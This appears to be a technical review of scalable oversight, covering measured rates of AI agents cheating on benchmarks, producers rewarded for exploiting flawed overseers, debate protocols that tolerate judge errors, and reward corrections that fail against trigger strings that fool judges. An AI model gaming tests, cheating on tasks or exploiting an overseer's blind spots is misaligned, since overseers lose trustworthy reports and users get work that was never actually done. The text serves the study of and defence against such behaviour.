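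Whether this was cheating depends partly on what the agents should have understood. In half of the runs, they were told to get the best public score without using the test labels. Averaging a user's past values is a sensible method if future data will come from the same users. The judges were also told to count a program as cheating if ordinary optimisation had produced a large gap between the two tests. The other half of the runs are better evidence, because the prompt explicitly warned against exploiting overlapping entities and duplicates. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

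Four models took part in both benchmarks:

| Model | Hack-Verifiable TextArena | BaitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest rate of the four models on one benchmark and the highest on the other, so a low rate on one kind of shortcut is poor evidence of how a model will behave on another. Both studies tested finished models, so these rates don't measure a proxy gap caused by training.

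### An incentive to err

If a producer never exploits its overseer during a training run, the overseer may still have errors that the producer didn't find. In a 2025 experiment, researchers therefore rewarded the producer for finding errors. They used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The producer, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, gave a clue meant to point to good words on a board and away from bad ones. A fixed program then guessed words in order of similarity to the clue, stopping when it hit a bad one. The true reward was the number of good words it guessed.

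The overseer was another program, to which the researchers had given a known flaw. For example, a negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words when it scored a clue. The producer's reward was

R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

where R_o is the flawed overseer's score, R_r is the score from a version without the flaw, and α sets the strength of the incentive. The term in brackets is the proxy gap on a single output, so the producer earned more by widening it.

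Suppose an honest clue scores 3 with both overseers, while a misleading one scores 2.9 with the flawed overseer and 1 with the sound one. The honest clue earns a higher reward in ordinary training, but the misleading clue does if α is above about 0.05, so training may reveal an error that it would otherwise have missed. The strength of incentive needed to produce misleading behaviour is therefore a rough measure of how well an oversight method resists exploitation.

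The methods differed clearly by this measure. When the overseer scored clues directly and ignored one bad word, an α of 0.375 lowered the true reward by about 0.65 words, while the overseer's score fell by only 0.05. In another method, the producer also named the words it was aiming at, and the overseer only accepted or rejected that list. This method showed an effect only when the researchers made the overseer ignore two bad words, and even then an α of 0.75 lowered the true reward by only about 0.3 words.

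When a second model pointed out dangerous bad words, the overseer no longer had to look for them, so its negligence did no harm. The way the researchers had programmed the overseer guaranteed this result. Neither form of help corrects an overseer that is biased in its final comparison of two words. The test also requires a sound overseer during training, so researchers can use it only on tasks where they already have one. On other tasks, they have to argue that real overseers fail in ways that resemble the simulated flaws.

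### Signals that need no true reward

Some methods test for exploitation without measuring the truth directly. Mahmoud and colleagues show the producer a checklist, let it write an answer, and then compare the answer's probability with and without the checklist. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the producer already writes what the checklist requires. During training, this signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores. The signal and those scores also peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

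Developers could therefore use the signal to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel of judges. But the signal cannot reveal a fault in the checklist. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until the end, even though the reference judges preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the checklist.

Wang and colleagues developed gradient fingerprints, which use the model's internal calculations. For each answer and the reasoning before it, they compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that text more probable. They compute it for small added components in five layers and compress the result into a short vector. An algorithm sorts the vectors into two groups, and a strong AI model reads 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the exploits.

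The method reached an F1 score of about 80% on programming and logic questions. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that really are exploits with the share of exploits that the method flags. An existing method that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer scored about 60% on both. An AI model that just read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. GPT-5's verdicts served as the truth on the logic questions, so any errors it made would affect those scores.

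These scores come from the period of training when exploits were common but not yet universal. On the maths problems, performance fell once more than 90% of answers were exploits, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. Very rare exploits would also be a problem. If a detector catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 20% of honest answers, 80% of its flags are correct when half of all answers are exploits, but fewer than 4% are correct when only 1% of answers are exploits.

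Training can also make a diagnostic useless without optimising it directly. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length in its answers to yes-or-no legal questions, and tracked a separate score meant to show when answers merely looked lawyerly. This score depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured, so training raised it from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Nearly every answer then had the same score, so the score could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

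A second check tested whether citations were plausible, but for case names it required only that each party's name have at least three letters. The researchers extracted 12 case names after training, and all of them passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. A check against a database of real cases would be harder to pass by accident. If developers add a diagnostic to the reward, it becomes part of the proxy, and the model will learn to exploit its errors too.

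### What an audit sample can show

Developers can also have people carefully check a random sample of outputs. If they check 3,000 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. This is because the probability of finding no errors at an error rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

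This limit applies only to the sampled model. Training a producer to write only outputs that initially had probability p takes log(1/p) nats, so another 6.9 nats could make it write only outputs that were previously 0.1% of the total. An audit before training therefore cannot replace one afterwards.

The limit also depends on which outputs the sample covers. If the overseer passes only one output in ten, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 300 that passed. If none of those are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate among passing outputs is 1%. An overall limit can also hide concentrated failures, since an average error rate of 0.1% allows a 10% error rate on 1% of questions.

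The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, the limit for 3,000 outputs doubles to 0.2%. If the producer has learned to make mistakes that the auditors can't see, checking more outputs won't reveal them.

### How scoring changes the result

Even with reliable checks, the headline figure depends, sometimes heavily, on how researchers count cases that are hard to score. The legal model answered 50.0% of 320 questions correctly before training and only 7.2% afterwards. But when Sahoo and Shenk counted only the questions it answered clearly, its accuracy rose with training, from 55.6% to 65.7%.

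The model had stopped giving clear answers to most questions. Its reward favoured answers longer than the length limit allowed, so it often ran out of space before the final line, where it was supposed to answer yes or no. The 7.2% is how often a user would get a correct answer. The 65.7% is closer to a measure of legal ability, but it is based on about 35 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%.

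BaitBench's headline figure also depends on the choice of denominator. Prasad and colleagues report cheating in 57.1% of all verdicts, 63.3% if they exclude runs in which the agent recorded no experiments, and 77.5% if they exclude the coin-flip task. Kimi K2.5 often recorded no experiments, so its low rate of 20.8% rises to 46.8% when those runs are excluded.

Researchers who want to measure a model's ability must decide how to count runs in which it cheated. Counting such a run as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The choice can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half of the time. If the success rate near 50% drops by ten percentage points each time the task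 length doubles, then counting another tenth of the runs as successes doubles the horizon.

### What a training report should state

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, recommend that researchers fix and report the model version, the judge and the number of attempts allowed. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a producer trained against an imperfect overseer, a useful report would include:

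- **Both rewards.** The average proxy and reference rewards on the same scale, for the starting model and at regular points in training. The gap alone can grow while the producer improves.
- **The reference.** The model, people or tests that stood in for the truth, their instructions, and how often they agreed with experts on outputs from the trained producer.
- **The amount of optimisation.** The number of training steps, the KL divergence from the starting model, the number of draws if the system selects among outputs, and the number of separate training runs.
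- **The audit.** How many outputs people checked, how they chose them, how many errors they found, and the highest error rate consistent with that result.
- **The counting rules.** How the researchers treated cheating, missing answers and failed runs, with the main result under each reasonable alternative.
- **The attempts to break the overseer.** Which triggers and shortcuts the researchers tried, and whether they gave the producer an incentive to find others.

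The report should also state whether anyone used the reference judge to make decisions during training. If developers save 20 versions of a producer and release the one with the highest reference reward, they are doing best-of-20 selection against the reference judge, so its score for that version will probably be too high. To get a fair final score, they need outputs and an evaluator that were not used to choose the version.

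## Debate protocols that tolerate some wrong judgements

On hard tasks, a person may be unable to judge an output as a whole, even if their errors have been measured carefully. Debate gives them a smaller question to answer. One AI system defends the output and another attacks it. The attacker disputes one part of the defence, the defender supports that part with narrower claims, and they continue until they disagree about something the person can check directly. The person's answer decides which system wins and earns the reward.

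*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large software change. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function's steps, the attacker disputes a call to a library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the software uses a different version of the library. A person can now settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

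### How one leaf can decide a debate

The possible lines of argument branch like a tree, so researchers call the small questions at the ends "leaves". A debate follows only one branch, so if the person misreads the version number in the software example, the wrong side wins, however good the other side's case was.

The verdict in a debate can depend on very few judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, a judge has to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of a debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. This saves the judge time but leaves little room for a mistake in any of those bits.

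Asking the person the same question again helps only with random errors. Taking the majority of 15 independent answers reduces an error rate of 20% to 0.4%. But if a misleading feature of the question raises the error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong 99.6% of the time.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debates in which the judge's answers are partly random and the judge can be asked the same question several times. Its guarantee covers K-Lipschitz computations, in which a change in the probabilities of the judge's answers changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. If the judge always gets some question wrong, the probability of the right answer to that question is 0 instead of 1, so the condition gives no useful limit unless K is below 1.

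### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors. His post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions:

H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The human can therefore answer the same question differently on different occasions.

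A verifying procedure M queries this oracle, and M(H) is the result. For example, M might work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask the human about every leaf. This would take far too long, so debate is used as a shortcut to the same result. But even if debate reproduces M(H) perfectly, it is safe only if M(H) is safe. If the human gets some question wrong every time, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

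Irving thinks developers are more likely to start with a procedure that would be safe if the human made no errors, or only random ones. He therefore adds an assumption, claim G, that H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong.

The protocol then gives one debater a new power. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks some questions for rejection, under two rules:

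- If the procedure asks the human a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
- R can mark at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If claim G is true, this allowance is large enough to cover every question on which the human errs, so Bob can correct all the mistakes that a false statement depends on. But Bob can also use the allowance to overturn correct answers, so a true statement needs an argument that still holds when he does. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument is robust to errors on a share ε of questions.

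The condition about computing power matters because finding the most damaging set of answers to rewrite could be extremely hard. Debaters with limited computing power could consider only sets they can describe efficiently. Irving expects some meaningful guarantee to remain, but he is not confident.

For example, if μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers. Each support for a claim is a separate question, and Alice wins if most of the supports hold.

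| Claim | Supports that really hold | Supports the human accepts | Supports left after Bob's rewrites | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, one support | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | Loses |
| False, one support | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0 | Loses |
| True, 31 supports | 31 of 31 | 31 | 21 | Wins |
| False, 31 supports | 15 of 31 | 25 | 15 | Loses |
| True, 31 supports, human wrong about ten | 31 of 31 | 21 | 11 | Loses |

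Without the rule, both false claims would have won. But the rule also stops Alice from winning with a true claim that rests on one leaf. The last row shows that Bob's rewrites can also add to the human's own mistakes, so a true claim is sure to win only if it can survive errors on up to a 2ε share of the leaves. The claim in that row would have survived with 41 supports, because 21 would have remained.

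The supports also have to be independent. If all 31 relied on one shared assumption, Bob could defeat them by rewriting the answer to a single question.

### Which questions the error rate describes

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions people ordinarily face, from the induced distribution, which is the questions trained debaters bring to the human.

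Suppose the human misjudges only one kind of question, which makes up 1% of the natural distribution but 60% of the induced one. Tests on ordinary questions would support an ε of 1%, yet the human would decide 60% of debates wrongly. The KL divergence between the two distributions could be as low as 2.1 nats.

How much Bob's allowance helps depends on which distribution the developers use to measure it. If they use the induced distribution, a 1% allowance covers only a sixtieth of the human's mistakes, and Alice can still win false debates with the rest. Raising the allowance to 60% would cover all of them but also let Bob defeat almost any true argument. If they use the natural distribution, 1% is enough to block every question of the troublesome kind. But Bob must be able to recognise these questions, and Alice loses any true argument that needs them.

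Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, claim G remains an assumption about how often people are right. An error rate measured on the induced distribution can also become outdated as soon as the debaters train further.

One alternative is to require a stricter bound on the error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person questioning a single model, whose answers can influence what the person asks next. The error bound therefore has to hold after every possible dialogue history, not just on average. Such a bound would rule out the jump from 1% to 60%, but it would be much harder to establish because it also covers conversations that have never taken place.

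### Using a snapshot as the classifier

Bob's classifier must give a verdict on every possible question, so it is too large to write down during a debate. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead:

1. After the debaters receive the question, the protocol saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
2. To find out whether the classifier marks some question, the protocol asks Cliff. It restores the snapshot after each query, so that earlier queries cannot affect later ones.
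3. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever Cliff rejects a question, Bob can set the answer.

Restoring the snapshot keeps the rejections consistent, so Bob cannot accept an answer in one branch and reject it in another. The debaters continue from a point after the snapshot, so they can also anticipate what Cliff will reject.

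Cliff must decide which human answers to distrust before the debate has shown which ones matter. Irving considers having Cliff make these decisions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the protocol cannot simply give each branch its own part of the allowance. The check in step 3 also requires samples from μ, which is a problem if μ is an unknown natural distribution.

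### Can anyone know how often the judge is wrong?

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asks how an experiment could establish ε when many questions have no known answers to check the human's against. Irving replies that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for example by giving a team of experts more time. Developers who also know μ can estimate ε by comparing these answers with ordinary judgements. This would miss any mistake that the experts share with the ordinary judge.

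Irving's other suggestion is that developers increase ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then reduce it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how many errors their arguments can tolerate, but not how many the human makes.

Wei Dai's second objection uses an analogy with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose that the debate is about one particular program, that Alice has no proof, and that μ gives equal weight to every program in some huge set. This program and any related ones make up a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can change the oracle's answers about all of them, and Alice loses even if she is right. Wei Dai assumes that Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question, as in the snapshot version.

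Irving's reply does not address this analogy, but the analogy points to a serious problem for ordinary questions too. In the table above, the 31 supports made up 3.1% of all questions. If μ covered a million questions, a 1% allowance would let Bob rewrite 10,000 answers, so an argument with 500 supports would have no protection. Restricting μ to questions relevant to the debate would solve this, but the debaters influence which questions those are, so the problem of the induced distribution would return.

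Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objects that a single error rate leaves out the causes of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and many of those are close to random. Mistakes caused by manipulation are more predictable, so a debater can plan for them.

### What the safety case sketch assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that debate training could make the agent honest in all but a small share of cases, and that the setting could tolerate the remaining errors. The agent would work in an offline data centre that developers regularly reset.

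Their argument requires that the human judge's answers, and those of the AI model that simulates the human during training, have only limited systematic error compared with reality. They expect random errors to average out over many debates. They would use trial debates as evidence for the claim about humans, but they list three weaknesses in this evidence: nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough, results from fields with known answers (such as mathematics) may not carry over to other fields, and people may have biases that no one has thought to test for.

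Buhl and colleagues also propose debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This would not catch a mistake the judge always misses. They suggest debaters could block claims that people are likely to misjudge, which is the idea behind Bob's classifier. Some errors will remain, so they assume each one does as much harm as the setting allows, and argue that a disaster would still take many errors. They do not think current techniques are good enough to make the whole argument strong.

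Irving has since split the same difficulty into two requirements. The full computation has to be safe even if some of its answers change slightly, and debate training has to produce something close to that computation. Systematic human bias can make the first requirement fail whichever debate protocol is used. He is particularly concerned about automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

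### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the human answers every leaf correctly. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. Alice still divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To expose the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, which could be infeasible for any computer.

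Prover–estimator debate removes the need to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a probability that is wrong and predict whether it is too high or too low. If one of the ten ranges must contain a factor but nobody knows which, Bob can give each range's sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. If Alice then chooses a true sub-claim, as is likely, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, so she can gain little reward. After a second round of the same kind, the error is at most about 0.01.

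This protection requires true arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-claim changes with a probability of at most δ, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can win on average. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

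The protocol also requires the estimator to have access to what the prover knows. Irving explains that this is reasonable if both are copies of the same model or similar models. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot answer.

None of this corrects the human's errors. In the theory, the human's answer at a leaf counts as the truth, and the comparison with that answer carries the largest reward. If Bob gives a false leaf a probability near 0 and the human wrongly accepts it, Alice can collect almost all of that reward. Bob will therefore learn in training to predict the human's answer, whether or not it is correct.

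### Theories that replace the error rate

Newer theories mostly limit how fragile an argument can be, instead of assuming an error rate on some set of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, one mistake would overturn the result, so Bob can win immediately. If she says that two thirds do, Bob picks one of those papers at random. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers Alice counted as favourable must be unfavourable, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them.

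With three levels of such claims, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so about 190 debates would raise the chance of catching it to 95%. But this calculation again assumes that the human judges every leaf correctly. If the human wrongly rejects 1% of the true leaves that come up, and one loss is enough to reject a claim, a true claim would survive 190 debates only 15% of the time. And if the human wrongly accepts all of Alice's false leaves, no number of debates will expose them.

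The same analysis shows how demanding Irving's condition is. Suppose that two thirds of the sub-claims at every level support the claim above them. Bob can overturn a claim by changing about a sixth of its sub-claims, and can overturn each of those in the same way. In a tree with three levels, Bob needs to change only (1/6)³, or 0.5%, of the leaves, so a 1% allowance would defeat the argument even if μ covered only its leaves. If the sub-claims were unanimous, Bob would have to change just over half at each level, but with seven levels that would still be less than 1% of the leaves. Alice's argument can survive only if it is shallow or ε is very small.

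Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. One AI system reports the result of a long computation that uses human judges' answers, and a verifier checks a few of the answers the system reported. This works if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers change. For example, if the system misreported more than 1% of the answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. Without this robustness, the verifier might have to check every answer.

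The same robustness protects the result from human mistakes, as long as they affect no more than a share ε of the questions in the computation. An error rate measured on ordinary questions would not establish that this condition holds. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority of several people's answers. These methods help with a systematic error only if the new wording removes its trigger or most of the people do not share the error.

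These results concern finding the right answer when debaters already play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who are still learning how the judge decides and who see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. Let d be the greatest number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters would make with a perfect judge. For every d, there are problems on which k wrong verdicts force any debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows.

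One of their examples has just two possible rules. With a perfect judge, debaters who cooperate make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. But if the judge is wrong in 10% of rounds, the debaters can be wrong in at least 15% of rounds, and more training does not reduce this. The researchers constructed their examples to be difficult, so typical problems may be easier. Even so, the examples rule out a general guarantee that debaters will end up at least as accurate as their judge.

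### How judges fail in experiments

Several experiments have measured the errors of judges who read whole debates about fixed questions. Their results show where judgements go wrong, but they are not estimates of ε, which concerns the small questions that debaters choose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies, in which a single model argues for one answer. Most of the errors in debates occurred because the debater on the correct side argued poorly, often choosing weak quotations, so a better debater might have prevented them.

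*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. Training the debaters to argue better would do little about such errors. In another 12 debates, about common misconceptions, half of the wrong verdicts concerned ambiguous questions.

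Irving considers most experiments since the original work on debate too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wants more studies with human participants. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and its result suggests that an AI judge may not be a good substitute for a person. If the result holds more widely, a simulated judge like the one Buhl and colleagues propose could add systematic errors that the human it imitates would have corrected.

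## Ways to repair the reward during training

Debate changes what the overseer has to judge. Developers can also leave that task as it is and limit the damage from wrong rewards by adjusting the rewards, checking some answers properly, improving the judge or making the system more cautious. These remedies require developers to know different things, and none works against every kind of error.

### Correcting for random errors

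If developers know how often a checker errs, they can rescale its rewards so that they are right on average. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Suppose that the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10% and the false-negative rate (FNR) is 20%. The denominator is then 0.7, so an answer that passes gets 0.9/0.7, or 9/7, and an answer that fails gets −0.1/0.7, or −1/7. A correct answer passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so their average rewards are

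0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1 for a correct answer

0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0 for a wrong answer

These are the rewards a perfect checker would give. But the rewards become more variable as the error rates grow, because the denominator shrinks. If the denominator were 0.1, a pass and a fail would differ by 10 points instead of 1.

A second version, which Cai and colleagues call forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights a passing answer by FNR and a failing one by FNR − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so training discourages wrong answers and, on average, leaves correct ones alone.

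Random errors only shrink the learning signal, so both corrections mainly change the signal's size. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in the learning rate.

As described earlier, a weaker signal makes training under a KL penalty settle at a lower accuracy. A formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) implies that this loss can be large or negligible. With the error rates above, a starting accuracy of 20% and a very strong penalty (β = 2), training settles at 34% instead of 41%. With β = 0.1, it settles above 99.9% either way. If the error rate is uniform, a developer could get much the same effect as correction by weakening the penalty. The paper also allows for error rates that differ between questions, where correction has a clearer advantage because it restores the balance between them.

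The usual GRPO calculation cancels these corrections because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers pass, for example, each passing answer has an advantage of +1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 9/7 and −1/7. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out that standardisation when they apply a correction.

In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small judging model. If a checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the judge overturns one of six sampled rejections, that suggests about ten of the 60 rejections were wrong, giving a false-negative rate of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. On six sets of maths problems, forward correction with rates estimated this way raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the rule-based checker alone,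 depending on the model. Using the judge's verdicts to overturn rejections directly did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models, so the judge was apparently more useful for estimating an error rate than for deciding individual cases.

El Mansouri and colleagues report larger gains with existing reward models, up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming. In some of their tests with artificial noise, a run with the correction beat training on perfect rewards. Undoing the noise cannot explain this result, and they suggest the correction also acts as a regulariser.

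### Why the correction fails against a trigger

The calculation above assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a checker passes every correct answer, and passes a wrong answer exactly when it contains a trigger, which a tenth of wrong answers do. The false-positive rate is again 10%, and the corrected rewards are 1 for a pass and −1/9 for a fail. The average reward over all wrong answers is still 0, but each wrong answer with the trigger gets 1, the same as a correct answer. Training will therefore reinforce the trigger just as it would have without the correction.

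No choice of error rates can fix this, because the correction depends only on whether an answer passed, so two passing answers to the same question always get the same corrected reward. Re-estimating the rates during training doesn't help either, because as the trigger spreads, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and the correction's denominator approaches zero.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their analysis, a residual bias remains, equal to the covariance between the checker's verdict and the direction in which an answer pushes the model, taken among answers of the same true quality. This covariance can be nonzero if the verdict depends on a feature of the text. In such cases, they recommend combining correction with a more robust checker.

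In a test of a milder violation of the assumption, the checker rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without correction, training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is a large gain, but the systematic errors were false negatives, which a producer can avoid by changing its format. Dropping the usual standardisation may also have contributed to the gain.

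In a harder test, the answer key contained wrong entries taken from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed in this test even when given the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

### Occasional access to the truth

A correct checker may be practical to use only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but when the fault would have caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing it required the perfect checker every second step.

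Even when the treatment worked, the model usually kept using the trigger. It learned to include the trigger in answers that were otherwise correct, so the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. After that, the model learned only from the steps with the perfect checker, which made training slower but led to a good result.

At 256 answers per step, a 500-step run needs about 12,800 correct judgements on the sparser schedule and 64,000 on the denser one. Those judgements are easy to get for arithmetic but very expensive if each takes an expert an hour. The training also leaves developers with a producer whose answers all pass the faulty checker, whether right or wrong, so they can't use that checker to monitor the producer afterward.

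Checks against the truth can be more effective when researchers choose where to apply them. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments that treated the model's most common answer as the correct one. In the first, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted the problems, but not if they picked them at random. In the second, a Lean proof had to confirm the most common answer before it counted, and the trained models did about as well as models trained on the true answers (35.40 against 35.56 on average in one case). All of these methods assume that the occasional check is correct, because a more careful judge with the same blind spot would also approve the trigger.

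### Better and hardened judges

Developers can also search for outputs that fool a judge and retrain it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this for the yes-or-no judge whose producers had learned to submit empty answers. The researchers found short strings that made the judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on those strings. Averaged over ten training runs, false positives fell from 655 to 42. The retrained judges also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two sets of problems.

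The median number of false positives per run fell less than the mean, from 168 to 40. A few disastrous runs had raised the original mean, so the main benefit was preventing such runs.

When the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the hardened judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Like the arithmetic trigger that worked only some of the time, such a string would help a producer mainly on problems it can rarely solve otherwise. A string accepted 31% of the time overall might also work every time on almost a third of the problems. The study used only one combination of producer and judge, so other producers may find other weaknesses.

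A more accurate judge may improve training only slightly when used as the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that a judging model called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained producer by only 0.8 points. One probable reason is that many of the errors such a judge removes are correct answers rejected for their unusual format. A producer trained with the simpler checker can learn to avoid those formats, as the arithmetic model did when it dropped a formatting mark.

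The other reason is that a fixed test measures only how often a judge errs on the test's own sample. Imagine a test with 500 right and 500 wrong answers. Judge A accepts 50 of the wrong answers, with no pattern to its mistakes, and is 95% accurate. Judge B accepts only five, all containing the same phrase, and is 99.5% accurate. Judge B looks much better, but a producer that learns the phrase can add it to every wrong answer and have them all accepted, while Judge A will still reject nine in ten.

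Low accuracy can still rule out a judge. In another study from the survey, training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the producer worse than it was before training, while training against those with 92% or more improved it. But high accuracy can't show that a judge is safe to optimise against.

Some faults are easier to remove from the task than from the judge, though such repairs cover only the faults that someone has looked for. One group of researchers checked 16 sample programs for each programming task to predict where incomplete tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the predicted false positives. Another group hardened the programs that grade AI agents and cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

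### Lowering the reward where judges disagree

When developers have several judges or reward models, they can treat disagreement as a warning. A simple rule gives each answer the reward

r = m − k · s

where m is the average of the judges' scores, s is their standard deviation, and k sets how cautious the rule is. A stricter alternative is to use the lowest score.

Suppose three judges score a padded answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all score a plain answer 0.6. The padded answer has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6. But because one judge wasn't fooled, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.28. Subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) lowers its reward to 0.42, so the plain answer wins.

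If the padding fools all three judges into giving 0.9, the standard deviation is zero and the rule deducts nothing. In general, judge i's error can be written as c + e_i, where c is common to all the judges and e_i is particular to one. The common part moves every score equally, so it shifts the average without affecting the spread. Adding judges helps the rule detect e_i but does not help it detect c. Training may even make the problem worse, because once the rule penalises errors that fool only some judges, the remaining errors that raise the reward most are those that fool them all.

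The rule can also penalize good answers when nobody has made a mistake. Judges may disagree about an answer because it is unusual, and the penalty then trains the producer to prefer conventional ones.

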